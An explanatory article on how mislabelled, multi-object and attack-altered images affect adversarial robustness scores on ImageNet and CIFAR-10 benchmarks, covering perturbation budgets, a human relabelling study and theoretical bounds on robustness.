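# Invalid and ambiguous images in ImageNet robustness benchmarks

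## What a robustness benchmark assumes about its images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list of classes, such as "horse" or "container ship". Researchers test it on pictures that people have already labelled and count how often its answer matches the label. A robustness benchmark applies the same test to harder pictures. Some are photographs that an algorithm has altered to mislead the classifier, and others differ in style, quality or origin from the photographs the classifier learned from. Many of the large robustness benchmarks build on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that has been the main test of image classification since the early 2010s.

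A robustness benchmark's scores are only as reliable as its labels. If an image's label is wrong, or becomes wrong after an algorithm alters the image, the benchmark can count a prediction as an error even though a person might consider it correct.

### Scores, attacks and budgets

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) gives the usual definitions of the two percentages that describe a classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels as the dataset does. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels as the dataset does after an attack has altered them. Both percentages use the same stored labels, and nobody relabels the images after the attack.

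The attack adds an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to the image, calculated so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. A computer holds a colour picture as a grid of pixels with three colour values each (red, green and blue), usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Let *x* stand for all the colour values of an image, *y* for its stored label, *f* for the classifier with its learned parameters θ, and δ for the change. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to *y*. The attack then looks for a solution to this problem:

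$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and *p* fixes how to measure the size of the change. Two measures are common:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single colour value, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$. A budget of 8/255 lets the attack raise or lower a colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the brightness range. The attack may use that full allowance on every value in the picture at once.
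- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$. The attack can spend an L2 budget on a faint change everywhere or on a stronger change in a few places.

No formula gives the exact maximum loss for a neural network, so attacks approach it step by step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the standard procedure, projected gradient descent, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It starts from a random perturbation within a set limit. At each step, it works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and moves the value a small fixed amount in that direction. It then pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. In their own training runs, they used ten steps of 2/255 each, with a limit of 8/255.

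The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same procedure. Developers attack the images during training and adjust θ to keep the loss low even after the attack. This produces a robust model, whereas a standard model is trained only on unaltered images. Robust models are less accurate than standard ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with standard models of the same architecture and found that the robust ones scored 8.5 percentage points lower on average.

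The formula fixes the label *y* and limits only the size of δ, as measured by a norm. It does not check whether *x* + δ still looks like a *y* to a person. The budget substitutes for that check, assuming that a small enough change cannot alter what a picture shows. Whether a given budget is small enough is an empirical question, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work that criticises such norms as measures of how similar two pictures look.

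### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most research on adversarial robustness uses one of two datasets. The first, CIFAR-10, consists of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten broad classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its test set has 10,000 images. The images are so small that a person often has to identify the object from a rough outline and a patch of colour.

ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet that benchmarks use, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Researchers test on its 50,000 validation images, usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. An image of that size holds 150,528 colour values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. ImageNet's classes are also much narrower than CIFAR-10's. More than a hundred of them are dog breeds, so a person may fail to name the class of a clear photograph even when its label is correct. This makes it harder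 to establish what people see in an ImageNet image than in a CIFAR-10 image, where anyone can tell a frog from a truck.

The standard L-infinity limit also differs, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) calls the 4/255 limit the most common setup for ImageNet models and uses it for untargeted attacks, which succeed when the model gives any answer other than the stored label.

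### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the current scores

Robust accuracy depends on how good the attack was. A weak attack leaves many images correctly classified and makes a poor defence look strong. By 2020 the field had produced more than 2,000 papers. The stated reason for creating RobustBench, a public leaderboard for tracking progress, was that it was still unclear which approaches worked and which only led to overestimated robustness.

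The leaderboard tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are refined versions of projected gradient descent, one of which maximises the usual training loss while the other pushes the image towards particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, and it needs no access to the model's internals. A model gets credit for an image only if it still classifies the image correctly under all four attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a large-scale study, AutoAttack improved on almost all the robustness evaluations in the original publications. Croce and colleagues also invite outside researchers to submit attacks adapted to a particular defence, in case developers tune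 their models to AutoAttack.

AutoAttack computes perturbations separately for each model, so models on the same leaderboard are tested on the same photographs and labels but with different perturbations. Reviewers therefore cannot check one set of attacked ImageNet images for faults and rely on that check for every model.

An early version of the RobustBench ranking lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The top model in the current CIFAR-10 ranking, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports 74.97% at the same budget.

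The highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet appears to be 71.54% under AutoAttack, reported in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had reached 71.0% with a model of about a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. That model has a clean accuracy of 83.9%. Its 71.0% was measured on the 5,000 validation images that RobustBench uses, at the standard perturbation budget of 4/255. A score near 71% on a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the half-point difference between the two results means little.

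The leaderboard lags behind these papers. When Bunzel reviewed it in 2026, its newest entry dated from 2024, and its top ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. This model is a Swin-L, a large transformer network, with a filtering step called MeanSparse that its developers added after training. The 62.12% was measured with AutoAttack and may be somewhat high. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse model at 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the method.

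Small test samples add uncertainty. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists 62.3% for a Swin-L without MeanSparse, on a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. Wang and colleagues give 59.6% for the same research group's Swin-L on RobustBench's 5,000 images. With only 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the choice of images could explain the difference.

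### Other ImageNet robustness sets

Attacks under a pixel budget are only one way to make ImageNet harder. Researchers have also built test sets that change the pictures in ways no attacker computed:

- ImageNet-C consists of validation images with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions.
- ImageNet-V2 is a set of new photographs, which its makers gathered by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.
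- ImageNet-A contains natural, unaltered photographs that a chosen classifier got wrong.
- ImageNet-R shows ImageNet objects as paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Hard collects pictures from several earlier test sets that classifiers still got wrong.
- ImageNet-D consists of synthetic pictures from an image generator, with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, that several classifiers got wrong.

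Papers often report results on these sets next to robust accuracy. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, for instance, tested their models on ImageNet-C, -A, -R and -Sketch as well as under attack. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) treats the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the style shifts of ImageNet-R as two of its six attack categories.

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-D all use a failure screen, a rule that builds a hard test set by keeping the images that chosen models get wrong. ImageNet-C gives each corrupted copy the label of the original photograph, as an attack benchmark does.

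### Three ways a label can fail

All these tests assume that the stored label is the right answer for the image the classifier receives, and that every other answer is an error. A test image is invalid when its stored label does not match what people see in it, whether the mismatch existed before the attack or the attack caused it. The assumption can fail in three ways.

An image's label may be wrong even before any attack. Suppose an annotator labeled a photograph of a weasel "black-footed ferret", which is another ImageNet class. A classifier that answers "weasel" is counted as wrong in clean accuracy, and also in robust accuracy if the attack doesn't change its answer. A classifier that learned the same confusion from the training data is counted as correct when it answers "black-footed ferret".

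Some images fit several labels. A photograph might show a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse on it. ImageNet has a class for each of these objects, but the dataset stores only one label per image, say "desk". Such a multi-object image is a milder case than the weasel because the stored label is correct, but the benchmark still wrongly treats "monitor" as a mistake. An attack can therefore count as a success just by changing the classifier's answer from "desk" to "monitor", even though a person would accept both.

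The attack may also have changed what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 test image labeled "horse" that people no longer agree is a horse after AutoAttack alters it within the budget of 8/255. They present it as a deceptive image, one that appears to show an object of another class. Other attacked images become ambiguous, and people cannot settle on any class because the original object has faded and nothing clear has replaced it. A classifier that no longer labels the deceptive image "horse" may be giving the same answer as a person would, but the benchmark still marks it wrong.

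Wrong and missing labels lower both clean and robust accuracy, and anyone can look for them in the original photographs. Faults that an attack creates affect only robust accuracy. To find them, someone has to look at the attacked images, which differ from model to model.

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that attacks on their best model make about 7% of CIFAR-10's test images invalid. The best ImageNet models fail on about 29 of every 100 attacked images, so if 7 of those 29 were invalid, they would make up about a quarter of the apparent failures. But the CIFAR-10 figure may not apply to ImageNet, which has larger images and a hundred times as many classes, and where attacks are allowed to change each colour value by only half as much. The Livermore team noted that earlier work had found invalid images at ImageNet's resolution, but left open how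 much such images affect scores on benchmarks other than CIFAR-10.

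## The CIFAR-10 study that measured invalid attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label the attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best model got wrong. They were testing researchers' long-held assumption that changing each colour value by up to 8/255, the standard limit, could not alter what a picture shows. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treated attacks within that limit as invisible to the human eye and gave example images in which some labels began to change at 16/255. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) cites an earlier experiment in which noise of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10.

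### How the study worked

The team had trained increasingly large robust models, and the trend suggested that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They wanted to know whether the trend was misleading or the benchmark contained images that nobody could classify.

The study's best model has 366 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly and 2,629 incorrectly. Its clean accuracy implies that it misclassified about 632 of those 2,629 even without an attack.

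Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 images on a web page, in batches of 100, at home or in the office over several days. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They saw each attacked image before its clean version, so the clean version could not influence their label for the attacked one. They had no special training because the team considered CIFAR-10's classes distinct enough. The instructions covered a few borderline cases, such as counting SUVs as automobiles.

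GPT-4 served as a fourth rater and labelled only the attacked images. Its prompt listed the classes and asked for an answer with a confidence level, but did not mention an attack. In a trial on some of the images, mentioning attacks in the prompt improved GPT-4's performance by about 5%.

An attacked image counted as valid if it met either of two conditions:

- at least two of the four raters gave the stored label; or
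- one human gave the stored label with high confidence.

All other images counted as invalid. The team didn't limit the term to images that no rater labelled correctly, because they found that people with low confidence were often right, sometimes by luck.

### What the raters saw

The rule classed 1,902 images as valid and 727 as invalid. The invalid images make up 28% of the model's apparent failures and 7.3% of the test set.

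The team classed 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, as deceptive, meaning that the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Their examples include a horse that looks like a dog after the attack, a cat that looks like a bird and a bird that looks like a deer. The second animal isn't visible in the clean versions. The remaining 440 or so were ambiguous. One comment after the study described attacks that blurred part of the object into the background.

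Deceptive images are the strongest reason to doubt the benchmark's scoring, but they make up only 2.8% of the test set. An ambiguous image has no clearly right answer, so an error on one is weak evidence about the model.

On average, people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, which was about 25 percentage points lower than their accuracy on the clean versions. Every rater's accuracy dropped by at least 21 points. GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of the attacked images correctly, or 44%.

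Attacks can also produce invalid images during training. The team showed that the weaker ten-step attack they used in training turned the same horse into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training then trains the model to classify that image as a horse. Addepalli and colleagues had described this conflict between label and image at larger perturbation budgets. When they doubled the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the clean accuracy of a standard adversarially trained model fell from 81.12% to 64.93%.

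### Scores without the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the invalid images from the benchmark. The model's correct answers stay the same, but the total falls from 10,000 to 9,273:

$$\frac{7371}{10000}=73.71\%\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\frac{7371}{10000-727}=79.49\%$$

They also estimated human accuracy on the same test. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, then added the average number of the other 2,629 that the raters got right. That average was about 1,675, which gives 9,046 of 10,000, or 90.46%. Of the 2,629 images, 1,902 were valid, and the raters got about 1,574 of those right on average. Counting only valid images therefore gives 8,945 of 9,273, or 96.46%.

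| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated average person | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid images raises the model's score and the human score by about six points each, so the gap between them barely changes. Most of the model's failures, 1,902 of 2,629, remain failures after the correction.

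The human estimate rose partly because the raters' own mistakes determined which images to remove, so their average on the remaining images was bound to increase. A new group of raters would provide a fairer estimate of the ceiling on the cleaned test set.

The paper also states that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels. That figure corresponds to the average person's estimated error rate on the full test set, which is 9.54% (100% minus 90.46%). The count of 727 is lower because the validity rule accepts an image even if some raters got it wrong.

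### The predicted plateau near 90%

The same paper contains a separate estimate of the ceiling, which comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. To fit it, the team trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of varying quality. For synthetic data as good as real CIFAR-10 photographs, their main formula is:

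$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The fitted constants are *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and *E* = 0.48. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and dataset grow, so *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images.

The team converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their trained models:

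$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of 89.8%, close to the human estimate of 90.46%. But the prediction is sensitive to the formula. A more complex version, which the team fitted to a wider range of data quality, puts *E* at 0.52, and the same line then gives 86.8%. With synthetic images from one of their best generators, the main formula leaves a loss of 0.56, which gives about 84%.

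A prediction of 90% also extends the line about 16 points beyond the data, because the best model has a robust accuracy of just under 74%. The relationship cannot hold indefinitely, since the line gives accuracies above 100% for losses below about 0.34. The accuracies used to fit the line also come from an attack that needs less compute than AutoAttack and tends to give scores about one point higher.

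The close match between the two ceilings is weak evidence that they have the same cause. The human estimate starts from the model's 73.71%, so only the remaining 26.29 points depend on the raters. If they had labelled between 50% and 75% of the failures correctly, the estimate would still have been between 87% and 93%. The same calculation with GPT-4's answers gives 85.31%.

The two figures also involve different models. The plateau is for a hypothetical model with unlimited size and data, while the raters saw attacks on an existing one. Invalid images could explain the remaining loss, but so could limits of the network design or training method. The team used only one family of networks and called for tests with other models and datasets.

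*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives a separate, theoretical reason to expect some ceiling on robust accuracy. The Bayes error is the share of cases that even the best possible classifier would get wrong because the image does not fully determine its class. The paper shows that with *K* classes, the lowest achievable robust error is at least *K*/(*K* − 1) times the Bayes error, which is a factor of 10/9 for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy therefore cannot reach 100% if the class of some images is inherently uncertain, but this argument alone does not show that the limit is 90%.

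### How reliable is the 7% estimate?

Sampling error is about 0.3 points because the test set is large. The raters, the rule and the choice of model are larger sources of uncertainty.

All three raters were on the team that ran the study, and they knew the images had been attacked. The web page also reported how often their answers matched the network's. None of this shows that they were biased, but outside raters would be more convincing. Three people are also too few to show how much judgements vary.

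The raters mislabelled roughly 11% of the clean images, or about 300 each, compared with about 950 each of the attacked versions. The 727 invalid images therefore probably include some that people could not identify even before the attack. These are still invalid for scoring, but the attack did not cause the problem. Each person labelled both versions, so a stricter count could include only the images that people recognised when clean but not after the attack.

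The validity rule may err in the opposite direction by missing many ambiguous images. Suppose an attacked image looks equally like a cat and a dog, and each of the four raters picks one of the two at random. At least two of them will choose the stored label in 11 cases out of 16, and the image will count as valid.

The raters also never saw the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly. If people would get 2% of those wrong, the human ceiling on the full test set would fall from 90.46% to about 89%. An attack could change what people see without changing the model's answer, and the benchmark would then count a wrong answer as correct. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies attacks of this kind, but only with large changes to the image, so it does not show how common the problem is at the standard budget.

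Because the study checked only the model's failures, removing invalid images cannot lower its score. The effect is probably modest. If 200 of the 7,371 correctly classified images were also invalid, the corrected score would be 7,171 of 9,073, or 79.04%, instead of 79.49%.

The main limit on using the figure elsewhere is that it describes only one model. Bunzel counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at the 8/255 budget. AutoAttack alters the photographs differently for each model, so the 727 faulty images are not a fixed list that applies to all of them. Finding out how excluding faulty images would change the ranking requires a separate count for each model.

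The share of invalid images may rise as models become more robust. Addepalli and colleagues observed that attacks with large budgets on robust models tend to make a picture look like another class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an ImageNet experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on standard ones. This evidence suggests that 7% is a poor estimate for attacks on standard models, and that a more robust model than the one Bartoldson and colleagues used could produce a higher figure.

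As the team noted, the 90.46% figure shows how often the correct class is still visible in the attacked images. It doesn't measure how well people resist attacks, because the attack targeted the network, not human vision. An attack that targeted human vision might mislead people more often.

### Later evidence

Fort (2025) offers some informal support in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Fort attacked a classifier that combines predictions from several resolutions and layers, with a budget of 8/255. One attack changed the classifier's prediction from "house" to "road", and another changed it from "sea" to "mountain". When Fort showed the two attacked images at a lecture at EPFL, most of the audience agreed with the new predictions.

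All four classes belong to CIFAR-100, a related dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images with 100 classes, and none is in CIFAR-10. Fort's accuracy figure for the model is also for CIFAR-100. The demonstration suggests that deceptive images also occur outside the Livermore model and CIFAR-10. It cannot show how common they are, because Fort chose two examples and gave the audience a short list of classes to pick from. Fort writes that such cases occur "not infrequently" but gives no count.

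Fort's note mainly corrected an earlier evaluation of this defence. A programming error had let the attack accumulate changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the intended limit of 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) kept to that limit in their corrected report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, and still reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 14% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10. They found that some of the resulting changes were easy to interpret, such as a cat acquiring features of a dog, while others were not. A model can therefore make some human-like errors without being very robust. Researchers also need to check the actual size of each change before they draw conclusions from what people see.

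In a survey reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants looked at 50 photographs of birds at 224 by 224 pixels, some unaltered and some attacked at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and judged whether an attack had altered each one. The instructions used a change of 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed image. Participants were not asked to name the birds, so the survey did not measure whether an attack made a bird look like another kind.

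As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the Livermore study. The team published 25 of its images as an online *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, in which visitors label the attacked version of each image before the clean one. It also offered to share more data on request.

Later papers have mostly reused the 90% figure without testing it. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) uses it as the threshold for human-level robustness when comparing how much computation different methods need. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of models with mathematically guaranteed robustness, repeats the 90% plateau and the Livermore team's estimate that reaching it would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. The team's best model took just over 10<sup>21</sup>.

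## How image size changes what a pixel limit allows

An ImageNet test image has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, but the standard attack may change each value by only half as much. We can calculate exactly how these two differences combine to affect the size of a change, but we can infer much less from them about what a person would see.

### Converting one budget into another

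Suppose an attack may change each colour value by at most *e*, and the image has *D* colour values. No squared change can exceed *e*², and there are *D* of them, so the L2 length of the whole change has a ceiling:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D}\delta_i^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{D\,e^2}=e\sqrt{D}$$

The change is largest when the attack moves every value in the image by the full limit. Its Euclidean length is then the limit times the square root of the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, whose square root is about 55, so a limit of 8/255 allows a length of about 1.7. A 224×224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388, so a limit of 4/255 allows a length of about 6.1.

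If an attack spreads an L2 budget evenly, each value changes by the budget divided by the square root of *D*. On ImageNet, an L2 budget of 30 allows a change of 30/388, or about 20/255, per value.

| Budget | Colour values | Largest L2 length | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.1 | 4/255 |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 150,528 | 24.3 | 16/255 |
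| ImageNet, L2 of 30 | 150,528 | 30 | 20/255 |

With the same L2 budget of 30, an attack could instead change every pixel in a 34-by-34 patch by half the brightness range and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

The standard ImageNet attack can therefore make a change 3.5 times as long as the CIFAR-10 attack can, but this doesn't make the change more visible. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, explain why with a thought experiment on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They replace every pixel with a block of *b* by *b* identical pixels, so the digit looks the same, only larger. Any change to an original pixel is repeated *b*² times, which multiplies the change's L2 length by *b* but leaves its L-infinity size the same. They prove that if a change of length ε can fool every possible classifier on a given share of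 the original digits, a change of length *b*ε can do so on the same share of the enlarged ones.

The same enlargement works for CIFAR-10, because 224 is exactly 7 times 32. If every value of a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the change has a length of 12.2 after enlargement to ImageNet's size, twice the 6.1 that the standard ImageNet limit allows.

A real photograph at 224 pixels also has detail that an enlarged CIFAR-10 image lacks. An attack can change each pixel in a 7-by-7 block separately, so it can add fine patterns that don't fit in a 32-pixel image. An attack on ImageNet can also add any coarse pattern that is possible on CIFAR-10, but at half the strength.

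### A theorem about all possible images

Larger images make classifiers more fragile in one mathematical sense. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) proved a theorem for every classifier of *n*-by-*n* images. It applies to classes they call "interesting", which contain at least one image and no more than half of all possible images. At most one class can be larger than that, so the theorem covers all the others.

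The theorem measures changes with a *p*-norm. For *p* = 0, this counts the colour values that differ. For *p* = 1 it adds up the sizes of the changes, and *p* = 2 gives the L2 length. Let *h* be the number of colour values per pixel, which is 3 for colour pictures, and let *c* be any positive number. Then fewer than a share 2*e*<sup>−2*c*²</sup> of the images in an interesting class (with *e* here the constant 2.718) keep their class under every change of size

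$$\left(2+c\sqrt{h}\,n\right)^{1/\max(p,1)}$$

Setting *c* to 1.63 reduces that share to 1%, so for at least 99% of the images in the class, some change of the size given by the formula leads to a different answer. At ImageNet's image size, that is about 633 of 150,528 colour values, or an L2 length of 25. At CIFAR-10's, it is 92 of 3,072 values, or a length of 9.6.

The proof treats every possible image as a point in a graph and links two points if the images differ in exactly one colour value. The number of steps between two points is then the number of values that differ. Suppose a large share of a class lay more than *k* steps from its boundary. Every image within *k* steps of those images would then also be in the class. But a known result about such graphs shows that any set covering less than half the points grows very quickly as it expands to include nearby points. The expanded set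 would have to contain more images than the class, which is impossible.

In L2, the change the theorem requires grows with the square root of *n*, the image's side length in pixels, while the average distance between two random images grows in proportion to *n*. Two images of random static are about 23 apart at CIFAR-10's size and 158 apart at ImageNet's. The required change is 42% of the first distance and 16% of the second, and the percentage approaches zero as images get larger.

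Dai and Gifford also derive a tighter L2 bound that accounts for the number of brightness levels. With 256 levels, it gives a length of about 6.3 on ImageNet. This is close to the 6.1 that the standard limit allows, but for two reasons it doesn't imply that attacks at 4/255 can push almost any photograph into another class.

An attack can concentrate an L2 change in a few pixels, where it would exceed the L-infinity limit of 4/255. As *p* grows towards infinity, the exponent in the theorem falls to zero and the size of the change becomes 1, which is the whole brightness range. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for the L-infinity limits that most benchmarks use.

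The theorem also counts all possible images, nearly all of which look like static. Dai and Gifford describe a simple classifier that adds up all the colour values and gives one of two answers, depending on whether the total is below half the maximum. At ImageNet's size, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the threshold is 75,264. The total for random static typically differs from the threshold by about 100, so an average change of 0.2/255 per value is enough to cross it. A photograph with an average brightness of 55% needs an average change of 13/255. The theorem holds for this classifier even if every existing photograph is far from the threshold.

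The theorem also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine someone in a room who labels whatever appears on a screen and leaves static unlabelled. The labelled images form an interesting class, so a small change can turn most of them into images the person would not label. But a change that is small by the theorem's measure can be easy to see. Their example is a line drawing of a parachute, which changes few pixels but is recognisable over a photograph or static.

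### Image complexity matters more than image size

Shafahi and colleagues derived a bound that does depend on the kind of picture. Take a random image from a class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of all possible images. With a correction to the exponent by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the probability that the classifier mislabels the image, or that a change of L2 length ε moves it to another class, is at least

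$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here *U* measures how tightly the pictures of the class cluster. If they are spread evenly over all possible images, *U* equals 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for more than 99% of them, whatever the image size. Real pictures cluster much more tightly because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. In the enlarged MNIST digits, *U* grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra pixels.

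MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, almost the same as CIFAR-10's 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. Yet Shafahi and colleagues found CIFAR-10 classifiers far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, and concluded that image complexity matters more than image size.

For real photographs, the bound predicts nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the space of possible images a class takes up. For food photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, their average estimate implies that *U* is at least about *e*<sup>18,800</sup>. A change of length 6 contributes a factor of only *e*<sup>−113</sup>, so the bound falls far below zero.

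To measure the effect of size directly, they then shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained separate networks for each size, 192 in all. For each network, they found the smallest change that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust food classifiers, the typical change per colour value fell from 4.5/255 at 64 pixels to 1.9/255 at 400 pixels, while the total L2 length rose from 2.0 to 5.2. When the task was to identify which of ten image generators had made a picture, the change per value fell by a factor of more than four.

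An attack can therefore fool a network with a fainter change when the image is larger. If people respond mainly to the strength of a change, more of a network's errors on large images should be real errors that people would not make. The experiment doesn't test this, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues assume that such small changes almost never alter an image's true label.

### Measured distances between classes

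If two photographs of different classes had very similar pixel values, an attack could make it impossible for any classifier to match both stored labels. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog differed by no more than 8/255 in any colour value. An attack that can change each value by up to 4/255 could turn both into the same picture, and no classifier could give that picture both labels.

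In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The closest differently labeled training images in CIFAR-10 were 54/255 apart. In Restricted ImageNet, a subset with nine broad classes, the figure was 46/255. Each image in that pair would have to change by 23/255 for the two to become identical, which is more than even a limit of 16/255 allows. The Restricted ImageNet figure excludes two very noisy images and three pairs of duplicates in which one copy is labeled "cat" and the other "dog".

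They also proved that a perfect classifier exists for classes separated in this way. It assigns each picture to the class with the nearest image. If the classes are at least 2*r* apart, a change smaller than *r* leaves the picture closer to its own class than to any other. To show that a neural network can do this, they trained one with access to the CIFAR-10 test images, and it reached a robust accuracy of 99.99% at about 8/255.

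None of this shows that the stored label still fits what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues found deceptive images on CIFAR-10 even though its classes are 54/255 apart. One altered horse image looks like a dog but is still closer in pixel values to the original horse than to any dog in the dataset. The nearest-image classifier would call it a horse, and the benchmark would count that as correct, though most people would disagree. Separation between classes keeps stored labels from contradicting each other, but a model could in principle get a perfect score while disagreeing with people.

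L-infinity distance is also a poor guide to resemblance, because it depends only on the colour value that differs most. Two copies of one photograph are far apart if a single pixel is black in one and white in the other. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports that labelling each Restricted ImageNet picture by its nearest neighbour gives an accuracy of 78.85%, so about a fifth of the pictures are closest to an image from the wrong class.

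These measurements cover only part of the benchmark. Yang and colleagues used ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels. *OCCAM* (2024) extends the check to the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet and also finds them generally well separated, with 4 duplicates under conflicting labels among 40,000 training images. Full-size images should be at least as far apart as their shrunken versions, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which cannot increase the largest pixel difference between two images. Splitting broad classes into narrow ones can reduce the distance between classes. Two similar photographs of different dog breeds belong to the same class in a dataset that has only "dog", but they are a close pair from different classes in ImageNet-1K.

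### How the ImageNet limit fell from 16/255 to 4/255

ImageNet attacks once used a much larger limit. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that 16/255 "has become the norm" for measuring robustness on ImageNet. This was twice the limit per colour value used for CIFAR-10. They argued that it was too large because an attack should not noticeably affect what a person sees.

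Qin and colleagues' main example is the first image in the ImageNet validation set, a photograph labelled "bobsled". At 16/255, attacks on their model removed the curb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background. In other attacked images, parts of objects from other classes seemed to lie on top of the original picture. They drew this conclusion from their own viewing of the images and did not test other viewers.

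The scores at 16/255 were also very low. The team tested three training methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using untargeted attacks:

| | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 6.3% |
| Adversarial training with a denoising network | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| Qin and colleagues' method | 47.0% | 6.1% |

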